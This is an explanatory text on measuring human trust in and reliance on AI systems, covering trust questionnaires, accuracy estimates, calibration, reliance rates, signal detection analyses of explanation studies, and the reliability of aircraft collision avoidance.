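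Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. In this questionnaire, all the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative ones. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, and that alone can make the items split into two groups. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of public trust in AI in China, shows how poorly answers to negative items can match answers to positive ones. Its six-item short form included one positive and one negative item that were both supposed to measure belief in a system's competence, but people's answers to the two barely agreed.

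McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but they kept the single total because answers to the 12 items were highly consistent overall (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, was 0.94 out of 1). This is a weak argument, since alpha can be high even when a questionnaire measures two related things.

It is safest not to combine trust and distrust items into one total. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, a total mixes them. If they only appear separate because of how the items are worded, a total mixes trust with the way people respond to negative sentences. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust, also objects to reversing the distrust items and adding them in. The practice persists. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, for example, reversed three items about risk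 and caution to get one trust score.

Short forms avoid the problem by dropping the negative items, but people who tend to agree with any statement will then look trusting, and the form cannot detect active distrust. A newer four-item form for AI-generated health advice covers both trust and distrust.

McGrath and colleagues' three-item short form distinguished good from bad systems at least as well as the full scale. People read a story about a virtual assistant that had previously recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. On the full scale, their average trust was 5.05 for the good assistant and 3.45 for the bad one. The gap was wider on the short form, at 5.22 and 2.66. Even one question may be enough to detect a change. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two established questionnaires with a single item in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients, and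 found them equally sensitive. Scharowski and colleagues prefer full questionnaires because a single question rarely captures a complex attitude.

These validation studies were easy tests. Participants did not use a real system, and the good and bad versions were so different that almost any sensible question would have separated them. A questionnaire that distinguishes a competent chatbot from one that says the sky is brown may not detect the difference between 90 and 96 per cent accuracy. McGrath and colleagues also report that trust scores predicted people's intention to use the system, but the intention items included "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close to a measure of trust itself. They acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions.

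Some items also have faults that no statistical test would reveal. For one item on Hoffman and colleagues' scale, users rate how far they agree that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. A guard who knows that the yard model is right 90 per cent of the time should disagree, and so gets a lower trust score for being well informed. Another item on that scale is about whether the tool works quickly. The last of Jian and colleagues' 12 items, "I am familiar with the system", had the weakest connection with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' data, which is unsurprising, since people can be familiar with a system they distrust.

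### Asking users to estimate accuracy

A more direct method is to ask guards how often they think the system is right. The company might ask for an overall estimate, such as "Out of the next 100 reports, how many will be right?" It might also show a guard a single report and ask how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100 per cent. The company can compare either answer with the model's measured accuracy.

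Such estimates have a right answer, so a researcher can reward people for accuracy. For individual cases, the researcher can pay 1 − (1 − r)² pounds if the report is right and 1 − r² pounds if it is wrong, where r is the guard's estimate as a fraction. A guard who believes that a report has a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 79 pence on average by saying so, but only 70 pence by claiming to be certain. A researcher cannot reward accuracy on a trust questionnaire in this way, because nobody knows what the correct score would be.

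In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measure in one experiment. They showed 418 British adults a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a score for the assessment's dependability, and an image marking the regions that had influenced the assessment. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the model did better on some sets than others. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task.

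The set of cases participants saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their slider ratings of trust and 6.8 per cent in their estimates of accuracy, but only 0.2 per cent in their final questionnaire scores. Even the larger effects are small. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they could judge the model only by how convincing each case looked.

People also hardly distinguished between the three sliders. The correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so asking all three questions added little to asking just one. If a designer has room for only one slider, accuracy is the best choice because its meaning is clear and there is something to compare it with.

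Asking guards for one overall estimate takes seconds, but the answer can't show whether they know which reports to doubt. The company could ask about day and night separately, though doing so would suggest to guards that night is different. Case-by-case estimates avoid this hint because guards rate each report as it comes and the researcher sorts the reports afterwards. The researcher can also compare guards' average confidence in right reports with their average confidence in wrong ones. But case-by-case estimates interrupt the work, and having to give a number may make guards look harder than usual. Asking about a random tenth of the reports would reduce both problems.

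Neither kind of estimate completely replaces a questionnaire. A guard may think the model is 90 per cent accurate and still suspect that the company installed it to monitor the guards. An item such as "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output" could reveal that suspicion, which a question about accuracy would not.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See (2004) name three properties of well-placed trust: resolution, specificity and calibration in the sense used so far. Resolution is how precisely users' trust reflects differences in the system's capability. If a system becomes much worse and trust barely falls, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system or particular moments. Functional specificity means that users have separate levels of trust for separate functions, such as spotting people and reading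 number plates. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the situation, for instance when fog comes in.

The guards' estimates show why calibration is not enough. They expect the model to be right 96 per cent of the time overall and 95 per cent of the time at night. Since one image in five is taken at night, they must expect it to be right 96.25 per cent of the time during the day.

| Images | Share of all images | Guards expect | Model achieves | Gap |
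|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 96.25% | 95% | 1.25 points |
| Night | 20% | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| All | 100% | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The guards' confidence is almost exactly right by day but much too high at night. A company that looked only at the bottom row would think they were just slightly overconfident. The night gap contributes 0.2 × 25 = 5 of the 6 points in the overall gap. Out of 1,000 night reports, the guards expect 50 to be wrong, but about 300 are.

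The figures also give a simple measure of resolution. The model's accuracy is 25 points lower at night than by day, but the guards expect it to be only 1.25 points lower, so their confidence reflects 5 per cent of the real difference. Their confidence also lacks temporal specificity, since it hardly changes when it gets dark.

The company might even choose the wrong remedy if it relied on the average. Suppose it put up a notice saying that the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the guards trusted that figure for every report. The overall gap would fall to zero, but the guards would now be underconfident by 5 points during the day and still overconfident by 20 points at night. A notice giving 95 per cent for the day and 70 per cent for the night would remove both gaps if the guards believed and applied those figures.

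Users don't always get the chance to learn where a system fails. Tomsett and colleagues describe military coalitions in which analysts may have to work with another country's model, on data unlike the data it was trained on. They argue that such users need to adjust their trust quickly and from case to case, and that both explanations and estimates of uncertainty can help. They illustrate their proposal with an invented scenario and do not test whether the two together improve trust.

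Before acting on a gap, the company should work out how precise it is. Suppose 30 guards estimated the model's accuracy at night, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error on their average is then about 4 points. The margin on the model's measured accuracy is about 14 points, because it was tested on only 40 night images. Together, these give a margin of about 15 points on the gap, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Asking more guards would hardly narrow that range, but testing 400 night images instead of 40 would cut the combined margin to about 6 points.

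### Why a questionnaire score can't be subtracted from an accuracy

Researchers cannot calculate the same gap from a trust questionnaire, because any conversion of its scores to percentages is arbitrary. Suppose guards average 5 on a seven-point trust scale and the model is 90 per cent accurate. To subtract one from the other, a researcher must first convert the 5 to a percentage. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 per cent, while counting from the bottom of the scale, which is 1 rather than 0, gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 67 per cent. Neither figure is the accuracy that guards expect, because nobody asked them for that. The middle of the scale does not correspond to being right half the time, and an item like "The system has integrity" has no equivalent in accuracy.

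In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the result depends heavily on the choice of questionnaire. People who watched the chatbot answer simple questions correctly gave it 4.57 on the trust items of Jian and colleagues' scale and 5.49 on another seven-point scale, which measures trust in a particular situation. If the lowest possible score is set to 0 per cent and the highest to 100, these scores become 60 and 75 per cent. Since all the chatbot's answers were correct, subtracting these percentages from its accuracy would suggest that the same people undertrusted it by 40 percentage points on the first scale and 25 on the second.

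Ventura and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their questionnaire, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and several measures of the model's performance. In four of the five experimental groups, the average score did not differ significantly from the model's recall (the share of melanomas it caught). Only one group's average score matched the accuracy its members had experienced. Whether most groups appear well calibrated therefore depends on whether a researcher uses recall or accuracy as the standard. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the matches were coincidental.

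Questionnaire scores are still useful for comparing groups, or the same people at different times. If the guards' average trust falls from 5.2 to 4.6 after the company adds an explanation, and the fall is larger than chance would produce, the explanation has probably made them trust the model less. To find out whether they now trust it too little, the company needs to compare their estimates of its accuracy for day and night with the measured accuracies. These estimates show only what the guards believe, so the company would have to observe them to learn whether they check more of the night reports.

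## Measuring when users rely on a system

Reported trust is only loosely related to reliance, so the security company also has to record what its guards do with the model's reports. Sun asked people how much they relied on an AI system and recorded how often they followed its advice. The two measures had a correlation of 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

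Behaviour can also change while ratings stay the same, as it did in the puzzle experiment with argument graphs. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of a model's verdict. About half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the verdict. Average trust in the model was almost identical, at 4.40 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it on a seven-point scale. But when people had misjudged a review and the model was right, those with highlighting adopted its verdict 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the others. The evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.05). Ventura and colleagues' skin lesion experiment could not have detected such a difference because it used only self-reports.

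### Counting what users do

Suppose the company shows its guards 200 images, 80 taken by day and 120 at night. At the accuracies the company measured earlier, the model is right on 76 of the day images and 84 of the night images, or 160 in all. For each image, a guard first decides alone whether it shows a person, then sees the model's report and gives a final answer. The guards' first answers are right on 130 images.

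| Guard's first answer | Model's report | Images | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | Kept the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switched in 40, kept the wrong answer in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Kept the right answer in 8, switched in 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Kept the wrong answer |

The guards get 110 + 40 + 8 = 158 answers right, or 79 per cent. That is much better than they did alone (65 per cent) but slightly worse than the model alone (80 per cent). Several measures can describe how much they relied on the model.

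The **agreement rate** is the share of final answers that match the system's. It can overstate reliance because it includes answers that people had already reached on their own. The guards agreed with the model on 182 images, or 91 per cent, but they had given the same answer as the model on 130 images before they saw its report. Guards who ignored every report would therefore still have had an agreement rate of 65 per cent.

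The **switching rate**, the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer, leaves out those cases. Here it is 52 of 70, or 74 per cent. It measures how much the model influenced the guards, but not whether it improved their answers. Guards who switched 52 times could have finished with between 142 and 178 right answers, depending on which answers they changed. If they had chosen which ones to change at random, they would have averaged about 152.

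When the answer is a number, researchers often use the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates a fetus's age at 150 days, sees a model's estimate of 170 and settles on 160, the weight given to the model's estimate is 0.5. It would be 0 if the clinician ignored the model and 1 if the clinician adopted its figure. The measure is erratic when the clinician's first estimate is close to the model's. A clinician who moves from 169 to 171 days after seeing the same estimate of 170 gets a weight of 2. The measure also ignores the fetus's true age. If the fetus in the first example is 150 days old, the weight is still 0.5, even though adjusting towards the model's estimate made a correct estimate ten days too high.

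Schemmer and colleagues' two rates take account of whether each answer is correct. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the system's answer when it is right and they were wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the system is wrong.

relative AI reliance = 40 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent

relative self-reliance = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 per cent

The guards followed most of the model's good advice, but they also gave up most of their own correct answers that the model contradicted. It is better not to average the two rates, because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

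The pair also shows why the guards did worse than the model. They gained 8 images by overruling it correctly and lost 10 by overruling it wrongly. Schemmer and colleagues turn this into a condition for people with advice to do better than either people or the system alone:

relative self-reliance × cases where only the user was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the system was right

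For the guards, the left side is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the right side is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so they fail the condition. As written, the condition only tests whether users do better than the system. In the hotel review experiment, the researchers picked reviews so that the model was right on exactly half. People without highlighting got 55.5 per cent right before seeing the model's verdicts and 53.9 per cent after, so they did worse with the verdicts but still beat the model. When users are better than the system, a designer also has to check that good switches outnumber bad ones. The guards pass that test, with 40 good switches and 12 bad ones.

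### What to divide by

Figures for overreliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The guards gave up 12 right answers. That is 60 per cent of the 20 right answers the model contradicted, but 9 per cent of the 130 right answers among their first answers.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 per cent. The second figure is a poor measure of how well teams resisted bad advice, because it is a share of all the questions they got right at first, including those where neither AI system disagreed with them. Teams did much worse when their first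 answer was wrong and one of the two AI systems agreed with it, failing to take the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

The names of the measures vary too. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, switching from a wrong answer to the system's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds little research on whether the competing schemes are valid across fields. Anyone who publishes a reliance figure should therefore include the counts behind it, as in the table of the guards' answers.

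Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user and the system start with the same answer, since nobody can tell whose judgement the user is following. Their two rates also can't account for new answers that come out of discussion. Gor and colleagues found that teams reached the right answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither they nor the AI systems had it at first.

### The trouble with asking for a first answer

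Unless users give an answer before seeing the system's, a researcher can't tell whether a user who ends up wrong was misled by the system or would have been wrong anyway. But asking for a first answer changes the task, because people may defend an answer they have committed to. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why participants in their experiment switched answers so rarely.

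Some evidence suggests that people rely on a system differently depending on whether they see its prediction before making their own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. Those who answered first had a more appropriate overall level of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A test that makes people answer first may therefore overstate how appropriately they will rely on the system at work if they see its output straight away there.

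To get around the problem, researchers can have guards judge all the images unaided and then again with the model's reports, although the guards may remember some of the images. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest predicting each first answer from the answers of people who worked without advice. Both methods only approximate what the guards would have said unaided at that moment.

Sometimes users rely on a system before it has produced any output, as when a guard skips a patrol because the cameras are on. Gor and colleagues measured this kind of reliance in another part of their tournaments, in which AI teammates could answer questions without asking the humans. Players could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, and together the teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with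 perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of the muting came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. Gor and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

An explanation can change how people rely on a system by helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones or by making them more willing to accept any output. Researchers can distinguish these effects using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise.

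The theory assumes that each output seems more or less convincing to the user, who accepts it if it seems convincing enough. Right outputs tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong outputs. The criterion, c, is how convincing an output must be before the user accepts it. Both come from two acceptance rates:

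d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the user accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. A negative criterion means the user leans towards accepting outputs.

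The guards disagreed with the model 70 times. In those cases, they accepted 80 per cent of its correct reports and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. The table compares these rates with those for two invented explanations, one that merely persuades and one that informs.

| | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Final score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 158 |
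| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 75% | 0.61 | −0.98 | 160 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 162 |

The persuasive explanation raises the guards' score, although it hardly improves their ability to tell right reports from wrong ones. The model is right in 50 of the 70 disagreements, so agreeing with it more often raises their score. If it were right in only 20, the same explanation would reduce the guards' correct answers by five or six. A rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The direct test is whether the explanation affects acceptance differently when the system is right and when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly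 between the two cases (p = 0.387).

Signal detection also changes the interpretation of the hotel review experiment. People in the control group switched to the model's answer 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 30 per cent of the time when it was right, so they barely discriminated between the two. Schemmer and colleagues take the group's relative self-reliance of 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people kept their right answers because they rarely switched. With highlighting, the rates were 31 and 39 per cent. The apparent improvement is modest and could be due to chance, because the standard error of each rate is about 3 points. In the same experiment, people who reported more trust adopted more of the model's right answers and more of its wrong ones, which suggests that trust affects the criterion rather than sensitivity.

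The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are different. A company can shift the criterion by telling guards that missing an intruder is worse than a wasted walk. It can raise sensitivity only by giving them information that differs between right and wrong reports, or by helping them use information they already have. (The formulas assume that convincingness follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, and they break down if a user accepts all or none of either kind.)

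### How well users could have done

The guards did worse than the model alone, so they would have done better by always following it, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But they made 12 errors by wrongly following it and only 10 by wrongly ignoring it, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published experiments and attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is based on how each decision turned out. A guard who follows a report that has a 90 per cent chance of being right has decided well, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

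They propose comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often each source is right in such circumstances, and always makes the better choice. Suppose the model marks each report as high or low probability, and the 70 disagreements divide as follows.

| Model's probability | Disagreements | Model right | Guard right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 44 | 6 |
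| Low | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The ideal guard would follow the model when the probability is high and ignore it when the probability is low. That gives 110 + 44 + 14 = 168 right answers, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always using the better of the two sources, here the model's 160. The difference of 8 right answers is the most a guard can add with this information. Getting all 70 disagreements right would give 180, but that would require information nobody has.

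The ideal guard switches in 50 of the 70 disagreements, or 71 per cent. The real guards switched in 52, so by this definition they overrelied on the model, but only just. To find out how much that cost, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone with the users' own switching rate. With 52 switches, the best a guard could do is follow all 50 high-probability reports and two of the others, for an expected score of 167.2. The shortfall of 10 images then splits into two parts:

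loss from relying too much or too little = 168 − 167.2 = 0.8 images

loss from following the wrong reports = 167.2 − 158 = 9.2 images

Guo and colleagues call the second of these discrimination loss, and divide both by the possible gain of 8 to compare experiments. Making the guards more sceptical would gain at most about one image in 200, whereas teaching them to look at the probability could gain up to nine in 200.

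They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did overrely on it, but this lowered their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. In an earlier experiment with fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' answers as well as the AI's. No explanation could have made people and AI together clearly better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the two together can outperform the AI.

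In this framework, an explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, who already extracts everything useful from the case and the system's output. It can help real people only by bringing their performance closer to that benchmark.

The benchmark can be hard to estimate. With only two levels of probability, counting outcomes is enough. But if every case is a different text, a calculation from the experiment's own data assumes that an ideal decision-maker could have predicted every outcome. That sets the benchmark too high and makes people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues use this estimate for their main results, though they report that a more cautious one, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that users choose between two answers, so it doesn't cover a clinician who settles on a figure between her own and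 the model's. It also doesn't show whether users who follow the wrong reports have misjudged the system or themselves.

### Five ways to present a language model's answer

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that suits signal detection well because participants only had to say whether an AI's answer was right. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems, so they had to rely on whatever accompanied the answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

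The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that is now old. Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer

Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after the fact, and it had to argue against right answers as well as wrong ones. In the example Palod and colleagues print, the answer to an integral is correct, and the argument against it mainly lists mistakes someone might have made, such as a sign error.

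The first two columns of figures below are from the paper, and the sensitivity and criterion follow from them.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
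| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also report, in a separate table, the share of right answers accepted (recall) and the overall accuracy of people's judgements, so the rates can be checked. Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted must equal recall + 100 − 2 × accuracy. This gives slightly different rates: about 61 and 53 per cent with the answer only, 76 and 55 with the trace, 75 and 58 with the one-sided explanation, and 68 and 47 with the two-sided one. The conclusions are the same with either set of rates.

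In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace distinguished correct from incorrect answers as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Their sensitivity was 0.57, against 0.54 with the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged about 60 per cent of the answers correctly. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that the two-sided explanation is the only one that "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs". The groups differed in their criterion, or how readily they accepted answers. Compared with seeing the answer alone, the trace made people readier to accept answers, while the two-sided explanation left their readiness about the same.

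Palod and colleagues also make the narrower claim that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than they did when shown the answer alone. But the summary of the trace also did both, by smaller margins.

Their measure of "false trust" has a similar problem. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

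They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In their table, however, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3 per cent. It was 43.9 per cent with the one-sided explanation, 43.6 with the summary, 41.9 with the trace and 40.9 with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation did lead people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers even more.

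### Checking the significance tests

The statistical tests in the paper's appendix compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group. They show almost no difference in the accuracy of judgements between the trace and the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). No test compares the trace with the answer alone, although the claim that traces persuade without informing depends on that comparison. In the published rates, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, and 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation.

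Two of the 12 tests on people's judgements are significant. People were less accurate with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons.

There are also signs that these p-values are too low. The appendix gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7.3-point gain in accuracy that runs from −2.6 to +17.0, so the true effect could be zero. For the difference in wrong answers accepted, the interval for the standardised effect size also includes zero. A more elaborate model can sometimes find an effect that a simple comparison misses, but in this case it appears to be more precise than the data allow. Each group made about 200 judgements. In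 a logistic model, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio between two such groups can't be smaller than

√(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.20

whereas the published interval for the odds ratio of 0.72 implies a standard error of about 0.15. With 0.20, the p-value would be about 0.10 instead of 0.032.

So the experiment does not show that any of the four additions helped people discriminate, or that any one worked better than another. By the sample-size formula used earlier for loan officers, detecting a 7.3-point gain in accuracy would take about 720 independent judgements per group. If each person makes eight judgements and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, this would require about 120 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part.

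### Choosing between equally informative explanations

If the trace and the two-sided explanation are equally informative, the choice between them depends on how serious each kind of error is. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation led people to accept about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers but also to reject about 7 more of every 100 right ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore better if a wrong answer could injure someone, and the trace is better if the model is usually right and its errors do little harm. If the model were right nine times in ten and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided explanation. In practice, they would probably accept more answers once they noticed how often the model was right.

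How much people know may also matter. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it, and conclude that two-sided explanations help most when people are unsure. This holds for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. They judged more answers correctly with the two-sided explanation (64.0 per cent) than with the trace (61.7 per cent). But people who said they could not solve it did slightly better with the trace (58.9 per cent compared with 56.7). These differences are small, and the groups are even smaller than in the main comparison.

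After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72 per cent of the two-sided ones and 57 per cent of the traces. The traces were the only format that the model had produced while working on the problem. People who called a trace helpful had accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who did not, but their judgements were less accurate (56 per cent against 67). The question came after the judgement, so some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

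## Aircraft collision avoidance: how reliable it is and how often pilots follow it

Aircraft collision avoidance, Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a trusted system, is unusual in having good figures for both its reliability and its users' reliance on it. Engineers have simulated huge numbers of encounters between aircraft to estimate how much danger the system removes, and radar recordings show how pilots responded to its instructions. Today's system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which international rules require on aircraft with more than 19 seats. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it isn't a machine learning system. But a pilot has seconds to decide whether to act on its output and no time to check it, which is a harder version of the security guard's problem.

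### How TCAS selects an advisory

TCAS is a last safeguard for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Their replies include their altitude, and TCAS calculates their distance from how long the replies take. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines to work out when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point.

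If this calculation predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It consists of a spoken command, such as "climb, climb", and a display of the vertical speed to aim for. The pilot should then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS never tells pilots to turn, because it can't measure the direction of the other aircraft accurately enough.

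To select an advisory, TCAS first compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, the required vertical distance is 400 feet, and an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute towards another below it. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute would be enough, so TCAS advises that. If the other aircraft were 100 feet higher, TCAS would advise the pilot to stop descending, and if it were 200 feet higher, to climb.

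When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both units pick the same direction, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its advisory and the other switches. TCAS repeats its calculations every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

All these predictions assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft reaches the target speed, typically 1,500 feet per minute. A slower response leaves less vertical separation. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from a collision, and one pilot gets an instruction to climb. If she responds after five seconds, she will have climbed about 460 feet when the aircraft pass. If she takes ten seconds, she will have climbed only about 335 feet,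 less than the 400 feet in the example.

### How much risk TCAS removes

Collisions are too rare to show how well TCAS works. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for passenger jets at about one in 650 million flight hours. The rate has fallen by a factor of nearly a hundred since 1970, but air traffic control and training improved over the same period, so the accident record doesn't show how much of the fall is due to TCAS. Engineers estimate its contribution by simulation instead.

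Researchers begin with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. To build a recent American one, researchers searched nine months of radar data for close encounters and recorded details such as altitude, speed and rate of climb. They also had to capture how these details are related, since aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example. The model can generate any number of new encounters that resemble the real ones. A computer simulates each encounter twice from the same starting point, once with TCAS and once without. The simulation that Kuchar and Drumm describe runs the certified TCAS software itself, along with models of sensor errors and of how pilots respond.

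The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally (about 30 and 150 metres). Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS

A ratio of 0 would mean that TCAS prevents every near collision, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it makes no difference. The ratio can exceed 1 because a manoeuvre can bring together two aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

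Near collisions can be so rare that a computer has to simulate billions of encounters to produce a few. Importance sampling reduces this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is of a dangerous type, a fifth of these end in a near collision, and no others do. The true probability of a near collision is then 0.2 ÷ 10,000, or 20 in a million. A million ordinary simulations would produce about 20 near collisions, but chance could easily make that 12 or 28. If engineers make half the simulated encounters dangerous, a million simulations will produce about 100,000 near collisions. The dangerous type is now 5,000 times too common, so the engineers count each near collision as 1/5,000 and again get 20 in a million, but with a margin of error of less than 1 per cent. It is difficult to know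 in advance which encounters are dangerous, but some methods find them by adjusting the selection over several rounds.

Katz and colleagues reported in 2025 that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it (a risk ratio of about 0.125), and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond (about 0.016). Their figures come from a 2009 study by Lincoln Laboratory, the American research centre where Kuchar and Drumm worked. Kuchar and Drumm's simulations, which used a model of European airspace, gave a similar ratio of 0.02 when both crews respond. When one crew does not respond, the ratio rises to 0.23, more than ten times as high.

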